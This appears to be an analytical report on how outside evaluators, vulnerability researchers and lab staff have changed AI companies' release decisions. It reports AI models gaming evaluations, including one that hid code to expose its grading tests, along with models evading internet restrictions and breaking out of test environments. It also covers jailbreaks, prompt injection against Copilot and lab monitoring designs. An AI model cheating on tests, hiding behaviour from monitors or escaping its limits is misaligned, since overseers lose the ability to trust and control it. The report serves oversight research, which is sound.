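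OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

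Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a laboratory procedure containing a serious mistake and must explain how to correct it. According to METR's (2025) account of the review, an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score might therefore determine whether OpenAI rated it High.

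After the review, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into biology procedures to create additional training data resembling ProtocolQA. It also added a troubleshooting test built from unpublished material, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. This appears to be TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and devised three faults for each. OpenAI replaced an outdated version of a virology test, tried stronger software for running the model in hacking tests, and reported separately how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the skill.

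OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Repeated attempts on every test.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model try each task several times and count its best attempt. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little extra from the others.
- **Removing ProtocolQA from the criteria.** The test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
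- **Combining open and closed models.** This would have estimated how far gpt-oss could help an attacker with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models already rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real attacks.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's account against METR's. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and a ninth, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High, as partly addressed. When METR raised this request again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore confirm that the tests had improved, but not that OpenAI had judged the results against a reasonable standard.

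OpenAI also accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. The outside advice changed the experiments but not the outcome. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. If the improved tests had put the model above the threshold, OpenAI would have faced a much harder choice.

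### The delay in July 2025

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it indefinitely, the second postponement in two months. Altman wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw it after release (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

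OpenAI's delay of about three weeks for safety testing looks like a success for private engagement, because the company was taking advice on its safety tests. The timing fits, since 14 business days is nearly three weeks. OpenAI seems to have continued its safety work during the delay, since its final biology comparisons include Kimi K2, a rival Chinese model released on the day of Altman's announcement.

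But nobody involved has connected the delay to the reviewers. Altman did not mention them, METR does not mention the delay, and neither METR nor OpenAI gives dates for the review. OpenAI may have scheduled the review long before and delayed the release three weeks for another reason. Gizmodo reported two other explanations: that OpenAI feared Kimi K2 would outshine its own model, and that it had found a serious problem just before the launch. OpenAI confirmed neither. The delay therefore can't count as a result of outside advice unless someone publishes a record of who asked for it.

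### GPT-5.6: blocked jailbreaks and unusual cheating

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI blocked jailbreaks that red-teaming firms had reported to it. METR found that Sol, the most capable version, cheated unusually often, but OpenAI released it with that tendency intact.

Four private red-teaming firms had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. OpenAI gave them a version that behaved like the product. Like UK AISI, they could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. They looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI tried the successful ones on longer hacking tasks because it worried most about jailbreaks that keep working throughout a multi-step attack.

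OpenAI revised its policies and safeguards while the firms were still testing, and reports that it mitigated every finding before launch. The firms had worked with the company on many earlier releases, so they already knew its rules and could build on old attacks. But OpenAI does not name the firms or disclose how many jailbreaks they found, and the firms have not published their own accounts. UK AISI also repeatedly broke the same safeguards, which shows that blocking every known jailbreak gives only limited protection.

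METR tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) wrote that it had detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbade. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

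METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. In Sol's case the estimate depended almost entirely on that choice:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

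METR did not trust any of these figures. It still judged, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It did not advise against release. It found some reassurance in the cheating, because OpenAI's own monitoring had caught similar behaviour inside the company and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR thought a lab that can detect clumsy misconduct would probably also notice something worse.

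OpenAI summarised METR's finding in the system card and suggested that the behaviour came from training the model to follow instructions better and to persist at a task. The card reports no change to the model as a result of METR's work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI advised people who use the model for programming to supervise it, especially on long tasks. Transformer objected that a beginner would probably notice the model's mistakes only after the damage was done, and that companies sell such agents on the promise that nobody has to watch them.

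Transformer also noted a result from Apollo that makes METR's finding less reassuring. In Apollo's tests, Sol remarked in 16% of samples that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or only mentioned them less often. Apollo found no evidence that Sol was substantially more likely than earlier models to scheme catastrophically. But METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, evaluators will not know whether the models have improved or learned to avoid detection.

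OpenAI's responses probably differed more because of the kind of problem than because of the testers. A lab can reproduce a reported jailbreak and block it with a classifier in days, without changing the model. A tendency to cheat comes from training. METR had the final checkpoint, so OpenAI could have removed the tendency only by training the model further and repeating many of its tests. Anthropic could repair Claude Opus 4 partly because it found the fault while still training the model.

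### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators who receive a finished model may also have too little time to study it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that labs and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The table lists some of the entries.

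| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
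| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the periods in the table is that long. The periods do not get steadily shorter, though, and the firms that red-teamed GPT-5.6 had more than a month. Many labs and evaluators disclose no testing time, so these examples may not be typical.

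The clearest drawback of a short testing period appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first snapshot on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Less than nine months earlier, it had advised Anthropic not to deploy a previous model. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lack of an assessment in the system card, but it released the model without Apollo's advice.

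Some evaluators told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't run large experiments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to labs granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This weakens private engagement, because an evaluator who presses a lab too hard over one model may not get access to the next one.

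### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that more time before launch would not solve the main problem. He wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or the lab's own tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin while the lab is still training the model.

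In mid-2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Anthropic and Meta have reported that models escaped from their test environments in similar ways. Tests run by outside evaluators carry the same risk. After an incident at UK AISI and a similar one at Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it arranges such tests.

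Based on its work on GPT-5.6, METR wrote that testing a model shortly before launch could never show whether training had taught the model to evade the lab's monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to tell.

Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for models that might act against their developers than for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't get it from a model that only the lab's staff can use. The risk of misuse still depends heavily on release, so testing the finished safeguards just before launch still makes sense.

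METR's finding could more easily have changed GPT-5.6 if testing had started earlier, but Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 illustrates a drawback of early testing. Early snapshots contain faults that the lab will remove anyway, and Anthropic's earliest ones were often incoherent. A lab can answer any alarming result by saying it has since fixed the problem, as Anthropic did, and outsiders cannot check. The final model would therefore still need its own test, which evaluators already say they lack the time to do.

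## Researchers who reported flaws privately: how many companies fixed them

Outside evaluators need a lab's consent to test a model before release, but once a product is on sale, anyone with an account can look for flaws in it. A researcher who finds one can check whether competing products share it. A few teams have done this and sent the same private report to every company affected. Their papers cover the companies that did nothing as well as those that acted, so readers can calculate a success rate.

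### How coordinated disclosure works

These researchers follow coordinated disclosure. They first report the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it. They use a channel the company publishes, such as a security mailbox or a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. Some companies run an unpaid programme that sets out what outsiders may test and offers them some protection from legal action.

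The company should then acknowledge the report. It tries to reproduce the flaw, decides how serious it is and tells the researcher whether it accepts the finding. If it does, it works on a fix, which might be a few lines of code or a new default setting. A careful researcher then repeats the original attack to see whether it still works. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps the flaw private for a period called an embargo, so the company can protect its customers before attackers learn of it. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes, whether or not the company has acted, and usually describes how it responded.

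A flaw in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further on their own data, went through most of these steps in early 2025. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No, of course I can!* that harmless-looking training data could teach a model to answer dangerous requests. After they spent about $85 training GPT-4o this way, the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from about 9% to 57%. They told OpenAI on 17 January, filed a formal security report on 23 January and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI's fine-tuning team and Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku model had the same weakness, confirmed that they understood the flaw and gave permission to publish.

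But the researchers do not report a fix by either company. The bounty shows that OpenAI accepted the finding. A company can pay for a report and still leave the flaw in place, perhaps because fixing it would get in the way of honest customers. Unless a fix comes to light, this case does not count as a private report that led to a change.

### Whisper Leak

Chat services encrypt messages between the user and the company, so an eavesdropper cannot read them. But *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that the pattern of the encrypted traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation. The eavesdropper might work for an internet provider or a government, or be using the same café Wi-Fi. In a country that punishes dissent, the topic alone could be enough to get someone into trouble.

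McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models. They asked each one about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings, mixed these conversations with more than 11,000 on unrelated subjects, and trained software to pick out the money-laundering ones from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They based this projection on a laboratory test, and real traffic would be messier. But the software improved as the researchers gave it more data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

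McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies of the flaw in June 2025. They sent 28 providers a technical description, with a demonstration for any that asked, and Microsoft's security response team helped manage the process. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined, giving various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or published in November.

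Four companies out of 28 is about 14%, but this is a lower bound because McDonald and Bar Or could count only the fixes they knew about. Besides the four companies, they thank Meta and some unnamed vendors for help in addressing the findings. A company that acted after November, or changed its service without replying, would not appear in the count. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba also had less to fix because they already sent their answers in larger pieces, which partly hides the pattern, though they probably did so for reasons unrelated to eavesdroppers.

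Even the figure of 28 providers is uncertain. The researchers tested exactly 28 models, hosted by only 11 companies, so "28 providers" may be a mistake for "28 models". If they wrote only to those 11 companies, the rate would be 36%. They thank Meta, which hosted none of the tested models, so they probably wrote to other companies too.

A fairer comparison of the companies' responses accounts for how exposed each company was. The table gives the highest score the researchers' software achieved on any of a company's models before the fixes. A score of 100% means the software separated the target conversations from the others perfectly.

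| Host | Highest detection score | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100.0% | September |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | October |
| xAI | 99.9% | August |
| Groq | 99.7% | None |
| DeepSeek | 99.4% | None |
| Alibaba | 99.1% | None |
| OpenAI | 98.9% | August |
| Lambda | 97.8% | None |
| Anthropic | 91.2% | None |
| Google | 84.0% | None |
| Amazon | 77.5% | None |

Eight of the hosts had a model that scored above 97%, and four of them fixed the flaw. The three least exposed hosts reported no fix. Companies therefore seem to have responded better when the reported flaw was serious, although Groq and DeepSeek had as much reason to act as OpenAI did.

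One of the four successes, Microsoft, counts for less because McDonald and Bar Or both work there, so the company learned of the flaw from its own staff. Without it, the count is three out of 27, or 11%. Working at Microsoft may also have helped them with the other companies, since a warning backed by its security team is harder to ignore than one from a student.

The fixes reduced the leak but did not remove it. OpenAI and Microsoft added random filler to each piece of an answer, which lowered the detection score on one model hosted by Microsoft from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought the remaining leak probably posed no practical risk with current techniques, but warned that better techniques could change that. They also tested hiding the real traffic among fake messages, which doubled or tripled the amount of data sent and still left a leak.

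Other researchers had already published a related flaw that made it possible to guess the wording of encrypted answers, and in March 2024 the internet company Cloudflare responded by adding the same kind of filler to its own AI products. OpenAI and Microsoft added theirs in 2025, which McDonald and Bar Or attribute to their own warning. Their private report apparently led these two companies to make a change that the earlier publication had not, though the earlier publicity may have helped the companies' engineers understand the report more quickly.

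### Shared caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, wrote to fewer companies and got a much better response. They studied prompt caching, in which a company stores the work a model has done on a recent prompt so that it can answer similar prompts faster. If all of a company's customers share one cache, one customer can tell from a fast reply that another recently sent a similar prompt.

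The Stanford team tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. It compared the speed of two sets of replies and counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. It found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. The team could check its results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models, where it found that a cache was shared only within a customer's own organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

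In October the team sent its results to all eight providers and gave them 60 days before publication, but it waited until February 2025 to publish. By then at least five of the eight had made changes. Some had stopped sharing the cache between organisations, and some had updated their documentation. OpenAI had shared a cache among all customers of a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, and it fixed this before publication.

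The team knew of at least five changes, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. Anthropic was one of the eight companies but did not need to fix anything, because it shared the cache only within an organisation and had told its customers so. If the five changes all came from the other seven companies, the rate rises to 71%. However, the researchers count new documentation as a change. They had recommended it because customers who know about the sharing can take precautions, but a company that only updated its documentation did not remove the flaw.

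The danger was fairly theoretical, since the team could not reconstruct other customers' prompts in practice when it tried. A public campaign around such a flaw would have been hard to organise, but most of the companies made changes anyway.

The drawbacks of the fixes probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A company can give each customer a separate cache and keep most of the benefit, because strangers seldom send long prompts that begin in the same way. Whisper Leak came from the way nearly every chat service delivers its answers, and each defence made the service slower or increased the data it had to send. The Stanford team also wrote only to companies where it had detected caching, and could show each company the result for its own service. The studies also differed in who reported the flaws, the deadlines and the number of companies, so two cases are not enough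 to say which difference mattered most.

According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), Boucher and colleagues warned the makers of several commercial language models that one invisible change to a text could disrupt the models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### Reports about particular products

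OpenAI and Google changed their products after a private report in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary customer could recover a small part of a secret model through the paid service. They copied the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. For less than $200 they worked out an internal dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they estimated that copying its final layer would cost under $2,000.

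The researchers told every company they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before copying anything, confirmed with the company that the attack worked, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

This was an unusually favourable case. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so both companies heard about the flaw from their own employees. The flaw also threatened the companies' trade secrets, which they would want to protect regardless of public opinion. The team does not say how many companies it told, so readers cannot calculate what share of them fixed the flaw.

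Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, reported a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers and reads other code in a project for context. Someone with access to the project could make a harmless-looking change to that code and so lead Copilot to suggest insecure code to a colleague. The researchers told GitHub privately and, after testing Copilot again later, believe GitHub has fixed the particular attack they described.

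That is weaker evidence than a statement from the company. The researchers don't say when they reported the flaw, and they quote no reply from GitHub. Copilot is updated often enough that a routine change to its model or instructions could have stopped the attack by accident. The underlying weakness also remains. The technique succeeded 73% of the time on average in the researchers' tests on eight leading models, and training models on examples of the attack did little to protect them. GitHub's fix therefore resembles OpenAI's response to UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which blocked the reported attacks but left similar ones possible.

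In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) found 14 flaws in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules and sample code for AI agents that pay for things on a person's behalf. One of them could allow someone to spend the same payment token twice. Louck also found 19 flaws in two other platforms, CoralOS and Fetch.ai. Louck notified all three organisations on 6 July 2026 and promised to withhold the technical details for 90 days, until 4 October. By 27 July, Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the AP2 reports on the ground that they belonged in its lower tiers. The other two organisations had not yet responded.

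Louck says that Google's reward programme declined the reports, not that Google refused to repair the flaws. Google may have had a defensible reason for declining them. Much of what Louck examined is sample code that shows developers how to build a payment system, and Louck found most of the flaws by reading that code, confirming only one of the 14 on a running system. But three of the flaws are in the protocol's specification, so a developer who followed it would reproduce them. The flaw Google acted on in 2024 exposed its own model, whereas the AP2 flaws would mainly hurt other companies and their customers.

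### Complaints that companies rule out

Piao, Li and Woods took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and read every disclosure policy they could find. They found that 64% of the vendors had a channel for reporting flaws: 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel, so a researcher who found a flaw in their products would have to guess whom to write to.

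Only 18% of the vendors explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that make their own models, 48% did, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed some AI vulnerabilities even though its policy does not mention them.

Companies whose policies do mention AI disagree about what counts as a flaw. The table shows how often Piao and colleagues found each type of problem accepted or excluded.

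| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing data that belongs to someone else | 9 | 0 |
| Taking actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a secret model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

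Companies readily accept reports of problems that would count as security flaws in any software, but they more often exclude complaints about what a model tells people. Several vendors say such output is expected behaviour, or that nobody has shown a measurable effect on security. Meta says some problems cannot be reproduced consistently. Google says a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's safety "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

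OpenAI takes reports about its models' behaviour through a separate channel that pays nothing, and Google has a reward programme for reports of abuse. Anthropic has expanded its bounties to cover universal jailbreaks. The written rules don't always determine which reports earn a payment, since OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues for a flaw that made its model answer dangerous requests.

The exclusions matter because they leave out problems the public worries about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. A parent who finds that a chatbot has given a child dangerous advice usually cannot report it the way a researcher reports a leak. The success rates for Whisper Leak and the shared caches are therefore weak evidence of how a company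 would answer that parent. Going public may work better for these complaints because there are so few ways to report them privately.

Bounties are also evidence that companies want to learn about flaws without waiting for press coverage. Of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. A cynic could answer that a bounty programme is a cheap way to stay on good terms with researchers. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise, not how they handle the reports. They could not see the rules of private programmes, which admit researchers only by invitation, or count the flaws that companies had fixed quietly.

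### Is a deadline public pressure?

A sceptic can accept that all these fixes happened and still deny that they were private successes, because the researchers always intended to publish and usually told the companies so. On this view, a 60-day embargo threatens companies with embarrassment when it ends, and those that acted were responding to that threat.

The sceptic's point about embarrassment has some merit, since a company that receives such a report knows that its name may appear in a paper, and perhaps in the news. But publication also teaches attackers about the flaw, so leaving it open becomes more dangerous once the paper comes out. That would give even a company with no interest in its image a reason to hurry. A faster fix before a deadline therefore does not show whether the company was avoiding embarrassment or attacks.

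Companies that received the same notice responded differently, so the threat of embarrassment was not enough to guarantee a fix. All the companies told about Whisper Leak faced publication of the same paper, but most reported no fix and several did not reply. Up to three of the eight providers in the caching study made no known change despite a stated deadline. Something besides the deadline decided the outcome, such as the cost of the fix or the quality of a company's security team. A deadline might still have been necessary in the cases where companies fixed the flaw. These studies cannot rule that out because neither included companies that received a report without one.

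The threat was also rather mild. McDonald and Bar Or named the four companies that fixed the flaw but did not say which ones had declined or ignored them. Companies could not count on that discretion in advance, and readers can see from the test results whose models were exposed, but companies that refused suffered little harm in the end. Cooperating did not prevent publicity either. OpenAI repaired its shared cache, and Gu and colleagues still reported that it had shared one, while noting the fix. An animal charity usually stops picketing a supermarket that makes a promise, but a researcher publishes either way, so the company has less to gain by giving in.

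The timing also suggests the companies weren't rushing to beat bad publicity. OpenAI and xAI fixed Whisper Leak about three months before the paper appeared. Both teams of researchers eased the pressure on companies by delaying their papers. McDonald and Bar Or waited so that companies willing to act could finish, and Gu and colleagues let their 60 days run over.

Reports without a long embargo give the clearest evidence that companies fix flaws without the pressure of a publication date. OpenAI took one day to fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI reported, so a distant publication date can't explain the repair. Carlini and colleagues mention no deadline, and they worked with OpenAI instead of warning it. However, CAISI had government backing, and Carlini's team had colleagues inside the companies. An unknown researcher may need a deadline to get someone to read the report.

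Louck's paper came out three weeks into the 90-day embargo. It left out the exact location of the flaws and the code to exploit them, but it named the three platforms and described the flaws in general terms. Any fix that Google, CoralOS or Fetch.ai made after 27 July would therefore fail the test of whether the company acted before the problem was public, even though the technical details were still secret.

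Besides putting pressure on companies, a deadline helps users learn about a flaw. Several companies never replied to the Whisper Leak notice, and McDonald and Bar Or could have kept sending reminders indefinitely. They eventually published, so people who use those services could learn that an eavesdropper might be able to tell what they were asking about, and could decide what to type.

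## Staff, advisers and internal safety tests: delays that began inside the labs

Employees and appointed advisers hear about a product while it is still a plan, so they can argue against launching it, whereas independent researchers can usually only ask a company to repair something it already sells. The changes that began with employees and advisers have required the labs to give up more than most of the fixes that outside testers prompted. In 2026 OpenAI shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT that its advisers had opposed, delayed GPT-6 Astra after internal tests, and cancelled the next version of Astra shortly before its launch. Other pressures, some of them public, were also at work each time.

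### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, at first only in text. Press reports and company statements give a fairly full timeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Hours later Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces on X that ChatGPT will offer erotica to adults. |
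| January 2026 | OpenAI briefs the council on the plan, and the members unanimously oppose it. OpenAI has already told them it intends to go ahead. |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch without setting a new date, but says the feature is still coming. |
| Mid-March 2026 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the council's warnings, which insiders had leaked. |
| By 26 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff and investors. |
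| September 2026 | Adult mode still has no launch date. |

The council's eight members study how technology affects people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and asking it questions. In January they argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". These details come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's investigation.

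Some employees worried that users would become compulsive, drift towards more extreme material and neglect real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse. Its age-detection system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million into the erotic chats.

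At least one senior employee, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy Ryan Beiermeister, had criticised adult mode before the council objected. OpenAI fired her in early January, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. The company told her that the reason was discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". No public evidence shows that her criticism caused the dismissal.

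The council failed to stop the plan in January, but the reasons for the March postponement are less clear. OpenAI said it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and it had already pushed the feature back several times. An anonymous source also attributed the delay to changed priorities. *OpenAI’s X-rated adult mode delayed over safety concerns, report claims* (2026) notes that this was consistent with OpenAI cutting back amid lawsuits, building on its GPT-5.4 model and seeking contracts with the US government. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems as reasons, and companies rarely admit that much about a disagreement with their own staff.

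The leak to the Journal cannot explain the March postponement, which came about two weeks earlier, but it may well have influenced the later decision to shelve the feature. When OpenAI postponed adult mode, it still promised to launch it. The Journal then reported that the company's own experts had unanimously opposed the idea, and by 26 March OpenAI had dropped the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives other reasons, drawn from the Financial Times. Investors thought the feature offered too little reward for the risk, and employees asked how it served OpenAI's mission. The company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment, and to concentrate on productivity tools. The OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents,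 also credits staff and investors, but it only summarises press coverage.

The dispute was never wholly private either. Child-safety advocates and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban criticised the plan within days of its announcement (Fortune, 2025). Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described as defiant. The company kept working on the feature for more than four months after that, so public criticism alone did not stop it.

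The technical trouble and the objections reinforced each other. The advisers had predicted that minors would get through, and the error rate showed roughly how many. OpenAI would probably have launched the feature over the council's objections, as it had said it would, if the age checks had worked, and it might have kept repairing them if nobody had objected. Once the company decided to do fewer things, adult mode was easy to give up because so many of its staff and investors disliked it. Internal objection was therefore one of several causes.

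OpenAI has not permanently cancelled the feature. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian press article, reported in September that ChatGPT still refused erotic requests and that OpenAI had set no release date. By then the company had gone without the feature's revenue for more than half a year. That is a larger sacrifice than issuing a patch, but a smaller one than withdrawing a product that already had paying customers.

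### A model withdrawn from internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and had given some employees limited access to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was in one case instructed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it got past the restrictions on its internet access and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the idea in their own work.

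OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. The company withdrew the model from its staff and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

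Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity, though it does not give the numbers. Some weeks after access resumed, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about the withdrawal until the company described it on 20 July, weeks after restoring access, so no public campaign could have caused it. OpenAI also gave up little, since it had no launch to postpone and lost only some weeks of use by its own staff. OpenAI doesn't say who decided to withdraw the model or whether any employee had to argue for it.

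The next day OpenAI disclosed that other models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test for which it had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. OpenAI had used what it learned from the withdrawn model to improve protection for everyday internal use, but not for the hacking test.

### The Astra pause

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

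OpenAI announced the finding a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security rules. It stopped several kinds of work at different times, although the announcement made the pause sound like a single event.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July | Case by case, under new controls |
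| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models intended for release | After the same incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | During the same period | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | 7 August | As each project met the rules |
| Astra's public release | Delayed by an unstated number of weeks | 3 September |

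eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause was only partial, since smaller training runs and product work continued. It still disrupted the company. In mid-August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

OpenAI used the time to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now runs code written by models in stronger isolation and has cut more of its riskier work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered most dangerous. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely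 breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

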